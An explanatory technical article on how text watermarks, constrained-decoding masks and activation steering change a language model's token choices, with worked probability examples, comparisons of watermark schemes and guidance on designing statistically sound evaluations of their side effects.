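# Side effects of watermarking, steering and constrained decoding on reasoning, code, calibration and later training

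## How a model's output is altered while it is being generated

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, randomly draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern the calculation. An operator can change the output without changing the weights by using a sampling-time intervention, which alters the calculation or the draw while the model is generating text.

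Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens, and someone with a secret key can later detect that pattern. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a required format, such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state to change its behaviour, for example to make it more polite or more likely to refuse requests.

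The side effects of these methods have recently begun to matter in practice. Since August 2026, European Union law has required AI providers to mark the text their systems generate, and Anthropic watermarks the output of its Claude models worldwide. Software that calls a language model also routinely requires replies in a fixed structure.

### From scores to a chosen token

For example, a model might be given the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" The right answer is no, since 91 is 7 times 13. In this simplified example, only four tokens can start the reply: "Let" (as in "Let us check"), "No", "Yes" and "Well". A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the figures below are made up, but the arithmetic is the same.

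The last step of the network gives each token x a score s(x), its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution:

p(x) = exp(s(x)/T) / Σ exp(s(y)/T), where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. With T = 1 and logits of 3 for "Let", 2 for "No", 1.5 for "Yes" and 0 for "Well", the probabilities are 60.9%, 22.4%, 13.6% and 3.0%. Adding the same amount to all four logits does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by e, about 2.7.

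T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator chooses. A low temperature sharpens the distribution: at T = 0.5 "Let" rises to 84.2% and "Well" almost vanishes, at 0.2%. At T = 2 the same two stand at 43.4% and 9.7%. A second common setting, top-p, cuts off the unlikely tail. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales. With top-p at 0.9, "Let", "No" and "Yes" survive and "Well" drops out. (Top-k is cruder and simply keeps the k most probable tokens.)

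The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose the token. If the four probabilities are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, "Let" covers 0 to 0.609, "No" covers 0.609 to 0.834, "Yes" covers 0.834 to 0.970, and "Well" covers the rest. The program takes the token whose interval contains the number, so a draw of 0.70 gives "No".

### Where each intervention acts

The best-known watermark works on the scores. In 2023 Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed selecting a random set of "green" tokens before each word and then gently favouring them. A hash, which is a function whose results look random but are always the same for the same input, combines the secret key with the preceding tokens and so determines which tokens are green at this position. The new distribution is

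q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(δ·g(x)),

where g(x) is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, δ sets the strength, and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. This amounts to adding δ to the logit of every green token. A detector with the key rebuilds the green lists and counts. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens will hold about 100 green ones, give or take 7 or so, and a text with 130 of them is very unlikely to be an accident.

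In the example, suppose δ is 2 and the hash puts "Yes" and "Well" on the green list. The probability of "Yes" rises from 13.6% to 48.7%, which makes it the most likely token. If "Let" and "No" had been green instead, the probability of "Yes" would have fallen to 2.1%. The hash doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so adding δ may favour a right answer at one position and a wrong one at the next.

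Another family of watermarks leaves the probabilities as they are and replaces the random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's own watermark of this kind, in which the key and the few preceding words determine which candidate the model picks, instead of an ordinary random number generator. The company compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi. Nobody at the table would notice, but an observer who knew pi could recognise the game from the list of moves. In the line picture, the 0.70 now comes from the key and the context. It still gives "No", and over many different keys each token turns up as often as it would without the watermark, so researchers call these watermarks distortion-free.

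A watermarking scheme's name is a poor guide to whether it distorts the model's output distribution, because that can depend on the settings. Anthropic's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and which picks each token by a tournament among candidates. Rieff, Staab and colleagues explain in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) that SynthID-Text preserves the distribution on average over keys when two candidates meet in each contest, but they also tested a distortionary setting of the same scheme.

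Constrained decoding is blunter:

q(x) ∝ p(x)·1[x allowed].

The bracketed term equals 1 if the format permits the token and 0 if it does not. If the program calling the model accepts only "Yes" or "No", the mask removes "Let" and "Well", and rescaling gives "No" 62.2% and "Yes" 37.8%. The odds between these two tokens are unchanged, but the chance of opening with the wrong answer has nearly tripled, because most of the probability was on a token that would have begun a check of the arithmetic. The mask also checks only whether the next token is permitted, which is different from sampling among the complete replies that the model would have given in the right format anyway.

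Steering acts earlier, before there are any scores to edit. As the model processes a passage, each layer of the network produces activations, a list of often several thousand numbers for each position. Steering takes the list h at some layer and substitutes

h' = h + αv,

where v is the chosen vector and α its strength. Researchers often obtain v by comparing activations on texts that show a trait with activations on texts that lack it. If the addition comes right at the end of the network, its effect is easy to state: leaving aside a final normalising step, each token's logit moves by α times a fixed amount, which depends on the token and on v. If it comes at a middle layer, all the later layers transform it first, and the only way to learn what happened to the probabilities is to run the model and look. Suppose a vector for agreeableness, at α = 1, raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and that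 of "Well" by 0.5, lowers "No" by 1 and leaves "Let" alone. "Yes" then goes to 33.3% and "No" sinks to 7.4%.

| First token | Unaltered | Green-list watermark, δ = 2 | Mask: "Yes" or "No" only | Steering, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 60.9% | 29.5% | 0% | 54.8% |
| No | 22.4% | 10.9% | 62.2% | 7.4% |
| Yes | 13.6% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Well | 3.0% | 10.9% | 0% | 4.5% |

The tokens a watermark favors change from one position to the next as the hash changes. A steering vector usually shifts the model's activations in the same direction at every position, so its effects can accumulate over a long reply. The constrained-decoding mask has no strength setting, and it has no effect where the model would have followed the format without it.

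Real systems combine these steps with temperature and top-p, and the order matters. Top-p at 0.9 removes "Well" if it runs before the green-list boost, but keeps it if it runs afterwards, when "Well" has a probability of 10.9%. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the output of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if a user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Anyone comparing altered with unaltered output has to hold these settings fixed, because they could otherwise account for some of the difference.

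### How one changed token alters the rest

Every token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third, given the first two), and so on. Changing one factor affects the input the model uses to calculate all the later ones.

Suppose that a reply opening with "Let" or "Well" tries the division and ends with the right answer 95% of the time, whereas "No" or "Yes" commits the model to an answer at once. The unaltered model then answers correctly 83% of the time, compared with 62% under the mask and 64% under the steering vector. Under the watermark, accuracy is 49% when "Yes" and "Well" are on the green list, but 94% when "Let" and "No" are. If all six ways of making two of the four tokens green are equally likely, the watermarked model averages 79%, slightly below the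 unaltered model. A test with a single key and a single prompt, however, could have shown the watermark either raising or lowering accuracy. The example is extreme because the answer depends heavily on the first word, whereas the choice of word matters much less at most positions in ordinary prose.

However, small changes do add up to different texts. Suppose we run a prompt twice with the same random numbers, once with the alteration and once without, and the alteration changes the chosen token at 1% of positions. The chance that a 300-token reply has no changes is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. After the first change, each later token follows different preceding text in the two runs, so the replies may diverge completely.

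Altering a model's output during generation can change the text without making it worse. Two unaltered runs with different random numbers also produce different text, and there are usually many good ways to write an answer. A model that takes a wrong step may also correct it later. Comparing one watermarked reply with one unmarked reply therefore provides very little evidence about harm, which can only be detected in rates over many prompts.

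### The European duty and who watermarks text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them as synthetic. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 2 December for systems already on the market by August. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty does not cover source code, very short sequences of characters or output that only other machines will read.

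A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. The European Commission counted 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini models in 2024, well before the duty, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. It planned to apply textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, while customers using the programming interface (API) get it only if they switch it on, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

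That last arrangement is convenient for research because outsiders can generate text from the same model with and without the watermark. Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models, including their output in its programming tool, Claude Code, even though the law exempts source code. The company says the watermark can change very few token choices in code, because most points in a program require one exact token where prose would allow several.

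A watermark must be stronger if its owner wants to detect it more reliably. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, but did substantially worse on mathematics. Rieff and colleagues examined reasoning at settings where detection reached at least 99%. Their watermarks may have been stronger than some now in use, though the two sets of figures are hard to compare directly because the texts differed in subject and length. Members of the public cannot check for themselves because both companies restrict their text detectors to approved applicants. Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal started the family of watermarks to which Anthropic's belongs, told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was disappointed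 by the lack of effective public tools.

Anthropic's announcement set off a dispute about text quality, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Some critics argued that a watermark must by definition make text worse because it influences word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, a co-chair of the group that drafted the code, replied that quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 200 tokens. The critics' conclusion does not follow, because a watermark that replaces only the random number leaves the average distribution unchanged, and one that shifts the distribution may shift it between equally good words. Bontcheva's reply does not settle the dispute either, because "quality" covers several properties, and a watermark may affect some without affecting others.

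Watermarking can damage a model's reasoning in ways that accuracy scores don't show. When Rieff and colleagues applied a distortionary SynthID watermark to the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, its accuracy on medical exam questions fell by only 3.2 percentage points, but the rate of correct answers resting on flawed reasoning, as judged by a second model, rose from 11.4% to 26.3%.

Code is less forgiving than prose because a single wrong token can stop a program from running. It is also easier to judge, because one can test it by running it.

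Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often the model is right. Intervening during generation may change the confidence itself. In the example, the mask raised the probability of "No" from 22.4% to 62.2% without adding any information about the number 91.

The remaining outcome appears only in a later model. Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's outputs (distillation), so the student's training data includes any changes that the watermark, mask or steering vector made to the teacher's text. The student may pick up a detectable trace of the watermark or other unintended habits.

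## Working out how much a watermark changes the odds

Anyone who knows a watermark's rule can work out by hand how it changes the odds of a single token. This gives a first estimate of the harm before anyone runs a model.

### The green list over a chain of 100 steps

For the green-list method, which researchers call KGW after its first three authors, Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered banning every token off the green list. A ban makes detection easy, but it fails where only one continuation is suitable. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and with half the vocabulary green, the ban would rule out "Obama" half the time. They therefore proposed the softer rule of adding δ to the green logits. They expected this rule to have little effect at low-entropy positions, where one token is nearly certain, because that token's logit is so high that the model usually picks it even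 when it is off the green list.

That is true of a single token, but a long piece of reasoning contains many. Suppose that at each step the right token has a probability of 99.9% and a wrong one has 0.1%. Let δ be 2, which multiplies a green token's weight by e², or about 7.39, and let each of the two tokens be green with probability one half. Four colourings are then equally likely. If both tokens are green or both are red, the boost cancels and the error stays at 0.1%. If only the wrong token is green, the error becomes

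0.001 × 7.39 / (0.001 × 7.39 + 0.999) = 0.73%,

and if only the right token is green, it falls to 0.014%. The average over the four colourings is about 0.24%.

The average error rises because an unlucky colouring adds 0.63 percentage points, while a lucky one can remove at most the original 0.1. As long as the error is rare, KGW multiplies it on average by about (2 + e^δ + e^−δ)/4, which is 1.3 for δ = 1, 2.4 for δ = 2 and 5.5 for δ = 3. Spreading the 0.1% over many wrong tokens instead of one hardly changes the result.

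If a solution takes 100 such steps, the probability that all of them are right is 0.999 to the power 100, or 90%, without the watermark. With the watermark, it is 79%. It would be 88% at δ = 1 and 58% at δ = 3.

This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every error is fatal and that the model never corrects one. It also assumes that the program samples from the full distribution. A top-p setting of 0.95, applied before or after the boost, would eliminate the loss by discarding the wrong token at every step. The example mainly illustrates that a change too small to notice at one token can matter over a long chain.

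### Three schemes that keep the average

The first watermark to replace only the random draw comes from Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, set out the resulting rule, Gumbel-max sampling. The key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking number R(x) between 0 and 1 for every token x, and the program chooses the token with the largest value of

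R(x)^(1/p(x)).

In the earlier question of whether 91 is prime, the probabilities are 60.9% for "Let", 22.4% for "No", 13.6% for "Yes" and 3.0% for "Well". If these words get the numbers 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, their scores are 0.22, 0.20, 0.46 and 0.18, so the watermark selects "Yes". "Well" has the highest number, but its low probability gives it a large exponent, which lowers its score.

We can prove that this preserves the average by matching each token x to an event that occurs at rate p(x). The quantity −ln R(x)/p(x) behaves like the waiting time for that event, and the token with the largest score is the one whose event comes first. Each event comes first with probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates add up to 1, so that share is p(x).

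DiPmark, described in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), keeps something closer to a green list. It uses the key and context to shuffle the vocabulary, then lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in that order on a line from 0 to 1. For a setting α of at most one half, the rule amounts to erasing the first α of the line and doubling the last α. The green tokens are those late in the order, so they gain probability overall. With α = 0.3 and the order "Yes", "Well", "No", "Let", "Yes" drops to zero. In the reverse order it doubles to 27.2%. Every order is as likely as its reverse, and any probability erased in one is doubled in the other, so "Yes" still averages 13.6%.

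SynthID-Text uses a tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it as follows:

1. The program draws candidates from the model's own distribution, allowing duplicates, and pairs them off.
2. A hash of the key and the last four tokens gives every token a score of 0 or 1, with fresh scores for each round.
3. In each pair the higher score advances, and a coin flip settles ties.
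4. The last candidate left becomes the next token. Most of their experiments used 30 rounds.

Willett (2026), in *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking*, works out one round for a token with a probability of 5%. If it alone scores 1, its chance rises to 9.75%. If every other token scores 1 and it scores 0, its chance falls to 0.25%. In general, a round with two candidates turns p(x) into

p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G),

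where g(x) is the token's score and G is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. Over many keys both g(x) and G average one half, so the correction averages zero. More rounds push the probability further from 5% under any particular key, but the average stays put.

The cancellation depends on each match having exactly two candidates. With three, a wrong token's probability of 0.1% rises to about 0.3% when it alone scores 1, falls to almost zero when only the right token does, and stays at 0.1% otherwise. The average after one round is 0.125%, and further rounds raise it again. Dathathri and colleagues call this the distortionary configuration and offer it to operators who want stronger detection and will accept some loss of quality.

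The table applies each rule to the 0.1% error. "Worst key" and "best key" are the least and most favourable outcomes of the hash at one step.

| Scheme | Error, worst key | Error, best key | Error, average | 100 steps all right, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 0.73% | 0.014% | 0.24% | 79% |
| SynthID-Text, one round of three | 0.3% | about 0% | 0.125% | 88% |
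| SynthID-Text, one round of two | 0.2% | about 0% | 0.1% | 90% |
| DiPmark, α = 0.3 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Gumbel-max | 100% | 0% | 0.1% | 90% |

Evidence about one SynthID-Text setting is therefore weak evidence about the other. Google compared user ratings on about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was significant. That test used two candidates, so it doesn't show whether using more would affect ratings. Rieff and colleagues found flawed medical reasoning under a distortionary setting, but this doesn't show that the two-candidate version has the same effect.

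For Claude, Anthropic cites Google's test. Anthropic's description fits the two-candidate version, but it has not published the parameters. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) lists the context length, the key schedule and the rules for repeated contexts among the undisclosed details.

### What "distortion-free" promises

Gumbel-max keeps the average error at 0.1% by choosing the right token under 999 of every 1,000 keys and the wrong token under the other one. But a provider does not use 1,000 keys for one prompt, so it matters what the average covers.

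Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several guarantees that earlier papers had conflated. The weakest requires only that a single token's distribution, averaged over keys, be the same as without the watermark. A stronger one requires the same of a complete reply's probability, and the strongest applies to several replies taken together. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, make much the same distinctions and call the three levels step-wise, weakly and strongly distortion-free.

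A scheme can meet the first guarantee but not the second if a context repeats within a reply. When the same few tokens recur, the hash produces the same numbers, so Gumbel-max tends to choose the same next token and the text can start to loop.

The third promise fails when two replies share a key. An unmarked model opens a reply to the prime-number question with "No" 22.4% of the time, so two separate replies would both open with "No" about 5% of the time. Gumbel-max with one key keeps the right distribution for each reply on its own, but it makes both replies open with the same token, so both open with "No" for 22.4% of keys.

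Wu, Chen and colleagues calculated how far a single key moves the next-token distribution. They measure the distance by the share of probability that has to shift from some tokens to others. For Gumbel-max, the average over keys is

1 − Σ p(x)².

This gives 56% for the prime-number example but only 0.2% for a choice between options with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. A fixed key therefore matters most where more than one option is likely, and has little effect on nearly certain steps.

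In their experiment, the distortion-free schemes caused no significant change in quality scores with one reply per prompt. They then generated 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, averaged the scores for each prompt, and measured the gap between the watermarked and unmarked averages. On translation, scored by overlap with a reference text (BLEU), two unmarked runs differed by 0.77 points. The distortion-free Gumbel-max scheme differed from the unmarked model by 5.64 points, more than KGW with δ = 2, which has no such guarantee and differed by 3.78. These gaps count both increases and decreases in score, so they don't measure a loss of quality. A watermark may consistently improve the translations for some prompts and worsen them for others.

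The problem mostly averages out across different prompts because new contexts act much like new keys. A benchmark of thousands of varied questions should therefore come close to the average over keys, even with one secret key. Stock phrases are an exception because they repeat the same context. This repetition may help explain why Rieff and colleagues still found more flawed reasoning in Phi-4 under DiPmark with a fixed key, although their data don't establish the cause.

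### Ten samples that are really one

People often generate several replies to the same prompt with a language model. For example, a programmer may ask for ten versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests.

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7 to the power 10, or about 3%, so pass@10 is 97%. If a fixed key makes all ten attempts identical, they succeed or fail together, and pass@10 averaged over keys is 30%. If the ten contain only three independent attempts, it is 66%. A single attempt succeeds 30% of the time in every case, so a benchmark that takes one reply per question would not detect the loss. Identical samples also agree however unsure the model is, which makes agreement a poor measure of confidence.

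Gumbel-max is the extreme case because the same prompt and key always give the same output. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* compares Claude's watermark to fixing the seed of a random number generator, which would also make the output repeatable. The comparison is slightly too strong for SynthID-Text, which still uses ordinary randomness to draw candidates and break ties.

However, little of that randomness remains after 30 rounds. Suppose two tokens have probabilities p and 1 − p. Two independent draws agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is 50%. A two-candidate round changes p to 2p − p² for a quarter of keys, changes it to p² for another quarter, and leaves it unchanged for the rest. Two draws with the same key and context agree 56% of the time after one round and at least 90% of the time after 30.

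The replies can still diverge. Once they differ in one token, the contexts that follow differ too, and so do the hashes. Pass@10 under SynthID-Text should therefore lie between 30% and 97%, depending on how many open choices a solution contains. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of variety between responses, but found that SynthID-Text kept more variety than Gumbel-max at equal detectability. Google's live test could not have revealed the loss of variety, because users rated one response at a time.

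Sander and colleagues likewise concede that their watermark could affect workflows that generate several replies and pick the best. They add that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning already give less varied output, so the watermark may have less variety to remove. They write that nobody has yet measured how this differs between model families.

### Masking, extra keys and their price

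Repeated-context masking is the standard protection against repeats within a response. The program records every context it has used for watermarking. If a context comes up again, the program draws the next token with ordinary randomness, without a watermark. DiPmark's generator has the same safeguard. In SynthID-Text, a setting K determines how many responses the record covers. With K = 1, which Dathathri and colleagues used in most experiments, the program clears the record after each response. This prevents loops within a response but not repeats across ten attempts at the same problem.

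A larger K extends the guarantee to K responses in a row. With K = 10, ten consecutive attempts would get back to 97%, if no other requests came in between. But the program has to store more contexts, and it leaves more text unmarked, which makes detection harder.

Implementations also differ on whether contexts in the prompt count as already used. Desyatirikov examined this on a small open model with a published test that looks for a watermark without the key. The test detected the standard version of SynthID-Text but missed a variant that counts prompt contexts as used, because the test has the model copy its context from the prompt. On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, ten initial configurations detected nothing. A redesigned test found that word choices shifted with the context. The audit was still inconclusive, partly because the model refused 44% of the requests,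 and more often for some contexts than others, so outsiders can't yet tell how Claude handles repeated contexts.

Wu, Chen and colleagues show why it is impractical for a provider to use a new secret key for every reply. Because the key behind a given text is unknown, the detector has to try them all. If testing one key wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, testing 100 independent keys at the same threshold will flag 63% of them. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more watermarked text.

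When the set of keys is limited, the same combination of secret and context must eventually recur. This is called a key collision, and there is a theorem that no watermark can be strongly distortion-free when it happens. A watermark leaves a signal only if at least some keys change the distribution, and using such a key twice makes the two replies correlated. Masking is consistent with the theorem because it avoids collisions by leaving no signal at repeated contexts.

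The argument that collisions are inevitable rests on the finite number of keys. Ten replies to one prompt collide at the first token because they all start from the same context, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token contexts.

The remaining remedies give up some detectability to gain variety. Wu, Chen and colleagues propose the beta-watermark, which shuffles the vocabulary as DiPmark does but moves less probability. At the watermark's strongest setting, the detector caught 94.7% of marked texts at a false alarm rate of 1%, and the translation gap was 1.24 points. A weaker setting (β = 0.3) cut the gap to 0.86, close to the 0.77 between two unmarked runs, but the detector caught only 40.7% of marked texts.

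Sander and colleagues instead keep two secret keys and choose between them at random for each token. If the program uses each key half the time, two replies with the same context get different keys half the time and can diverge. A detector that weighs both keys equally then needs twice as much text to reach the same confidence. Their default uses the second key for only 10% of tokens. This preserves about 90% of the signal, but two replies with the same context still share a key 82% of the time.

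## Designing a comparison that can show harm

Even an unaltered model scores differently from one run to the next. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran the small open model Qwen2.5-7B twice on 27 hard maths problems with the same settings. The model solved 19 problems the first time and 15 the second. If the second run had carried a watermark, a reader could easily have blamed it for the drop of 15 percentage points. Most of the effects worked out by hand so far are much smaller, so a test needs careful design to distinguish them from noise.

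### Setting up the two conditions

The two conditions should share the model, prompts, decoding settings and hardware, so that the intervention is the only difference. Kaplan ran an unmodified model on two machines at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token. The outputs still diverged after a few hundred tokens, because the machines added numbers in a different order and so rounded them differently.

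Setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise would defeat the purpose of testing a distortion-free watermark, because it leaves no random draw for the key to replace. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it in general because it changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the noise. In one of its examples, a true-or-false test, setting the temperature to 0 triples the part of the variance that extra sampling cannot remove.

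The next step is to run the unaltered model at least twice on every prompt to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. Kaplan found that two unaltered runs differed on 9 of 40 hard maths and programming problems.

It also helps to run the intervention's own code with its strength set to zero. If scores still change, the software is at fault. For the green-list watermark KGW, this means setting δ = 0. Gumbel-max has no such setting, but replacing its keyed random numbers with fresh ones serves the same purpose. A control of this kind exposed two defects in Kaplan's own code that would otherwise have looked like quality effects. Another useful control is a setting known to cause harm, such as KGW with a very large δ, because a test that misses that harm cannot rule out subtler damage.

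Finally, testing the watermarked model requires several keys, just as testing the unaltered model requires several random seeds. Under Gumbel-max, five runs with a single key would all give the same answers.

### Comparing at equal strength

Researchers can make almost any watermark look better than another by choosing the settings. In the earlier example of a 100-step solution, KGW lowered accuracy by 2 points at δ = 1 and by 32 points at δ = 3. A fair comparison requires tuning each watermark until its detector catches the same share of marked texts, at the same text length and false alarm rate, before comparing accuracy.

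Dathathri and colleagues did the reverse by holding the loss in text quality equal and comparing detection. On 200-token texts, the distortionary version of SynthID-Text was much easier to detect than KGW at the same loss in quality. They measured quality by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the text well. But perplexity is a weak guide to correctness. Kaplan found a response that had collapsed into repetition but had a lower perplexity (1.151) than the normal response (1.239).

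The tuning has to use the same kind of text as the accuracy test. Sander and colleagues applied their TextSeal watermark at one setting to answers in five languages. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 83.3% of the Arabic answers but 51.0% of the Japanese ones.

Steering vectors are most naturally matched by how much they change the behaviour they target. Matching them by strength α would not make them comparable, because vectors differ in length and act at different layers. If two vectors are both meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, one can raise α for each until the model refuses 90% of such requests in a separate set of prompts, and then compare accuracy on ordinary questions. A format mask has no strength to tune, but the prompt must be the same with and without it, and some studies of formats have not ensured this.

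### Extracting and counting the answers

A program usually extracts the final answer from the model's reply, and its rules can affect the score more than the intervention does. Sander and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5-27B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in two experiments with the same temperature and limit on reasoning. Without a watermark, the model scored 49.2% in one and 87.6% in the other. Chance cannot explain a 38-point gap, so the experiments probably differed in their prompts, questions or answer extraction. Adding the watermark changed the score by less than 3 points in each experiment.

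What counts as harm can also depend on the scoring rules. In a single run on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the model passed 93.3% with the watermark and 97.0% without it. Every program that failed only with the watermark lacked a line importing a standard Python component. If the test program had added common imports automatically, there would have been no drop, but a user running the code as written would have got an error. Either rule is defensible, but the tester has to choose before seeing the results.

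The two HumanEval scores correspond to 11 failures with the watermark and 5 without. If the 5 are all among the 11, six answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way. Chance would produce a split that uneven only 3% of the time. If the two sets of failures do not overlap, 11 answers changed from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 21% of the time. The net loss is six in both cases, so readers also need the number of answers that changed in each direction to judge whether the loss could be due to chance.

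This calculation is called McNemar's test. Sander and colleagues used it on 6,000 questions put to another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model refused 21 questions only with the watermark and 15 only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It also helps to record reply length, because a reply that hits the token limit may never reach an answer. In the same experiment, the average reasoning trace grew from 207 to 240 tokens with the watermark. Sander and colleagues attribute the increase to sampling variance. They may be right, but the traces grew in all five languages, so the experiment is worth repeating with new keys.

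### How many questions it takes

Suppose an intervention turns 5.5% of answers from right to wrong and 4.5% from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls by one point. If w and r stand for these two shares, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (w + r − (w − r)²) / (w − r)².

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real drop, at 80%. The formula gives about 7,800 questions. Detecting a two-point drop with the same share of changed answers would take only about 2,000, because the required number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the drop.

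This assumes that both conditions use the same questions. A hard question then tends to lower both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference.

| Design | Questions needed to detect a one-point drop |
|---|---|
| Different questions in each condition, accuracy near 80% | 25,600 per condition |
| Same questions, 22.5% of answers change | 17,700 |
| Same questions, 10% of answers change | 7,800 |
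| Same questions, 10% change, five answers averaged per condition | 1,600 |

The 22.5% is the rate at which repeated runs of Kaplan's unaltered model disagreed on hard problems. The last row assumes that all the changes come from random draws and that each of the five watermarked answers uses a different key. Averaging reduces the number of questions needed but not the computing time, since the model still writes about 7,800 answers in each condition.

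HumanEval has only 164 problems, which is far too few for this purpose. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164), or about 3 points. If 10% of answers change, the smallest drop it can detect with 80% power is about 7 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that for two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant if the analysis doesn't pair their results by question. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

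However, rerunning a fixed set of questions measures only the noise in the model's answers, not how the result would change with another set of equally good questions. Wang gives the example of two models that always repeat their answers and score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions. Reruns would show no variation, yet the second model may be no better than the first.

Published error bars are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%. One cause is treating related questions as independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Repeated answers to the same question are also related, so the 820 answers from five runs of HumanEval are not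 independent.

Testing on many benchmarks makes a false alarm more likely. With 12 independent benchmarks and a 5% false alarm rate on each, a harmless watermark would appear to change at least one score 46% of the time. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

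### Showing that there is no harm

A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that an intervention is harmless. Suppose an intervention changes 8 of the 164 HumanEval answers from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The net change is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.8 to +4.8 percentage points, so the intervention could still lower accuracy by 4 points.

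In an equivalence test, the tester chooses the largest acceptable difference, called the equivalence margin, before the experiment. The tester then claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate. If the margin is one point, 10% of answers change and there is no true difference, about 8,600 questions give an 80% chance of passing. A tester who cares only about harm can check just the lower end of the interval, which takes about 6,200 questions.

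Sander and colleagues ran an equivalence test on human preferences. For each of the 6,000 questions, three raters compared the answers with and without the watermark. They preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the unmarked one in 620, and the rest were ties. The 90% interval for the difference, −0.6 to +1.4 points, lies well inside the chosen margin of 5 points. Arabic on its own narrowly failed the test, but only because raters slightly preferred the watermarked answers in that language.

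Five points would be a generous margin for accuracy. A model that scores 80% on an exam could fall almost to 75% and still count as equivalent, even though it would give nearly a quarter more wrong answers.

### TextSeal's repeated benchmark runs

Sander and colleagues also repeated five benchmarks on Qwen 3.5-27B to see how much the scores vary. The benchmarks were AIME (competition maths), GSM8K (school word problems), HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs), and MMLU. They used five random seeds without the watermark and five secret keys with it, at a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 3,000 reasoning tokens. They tested the watermark both with and without n-gram deduplication, their name for repeated-context masking.

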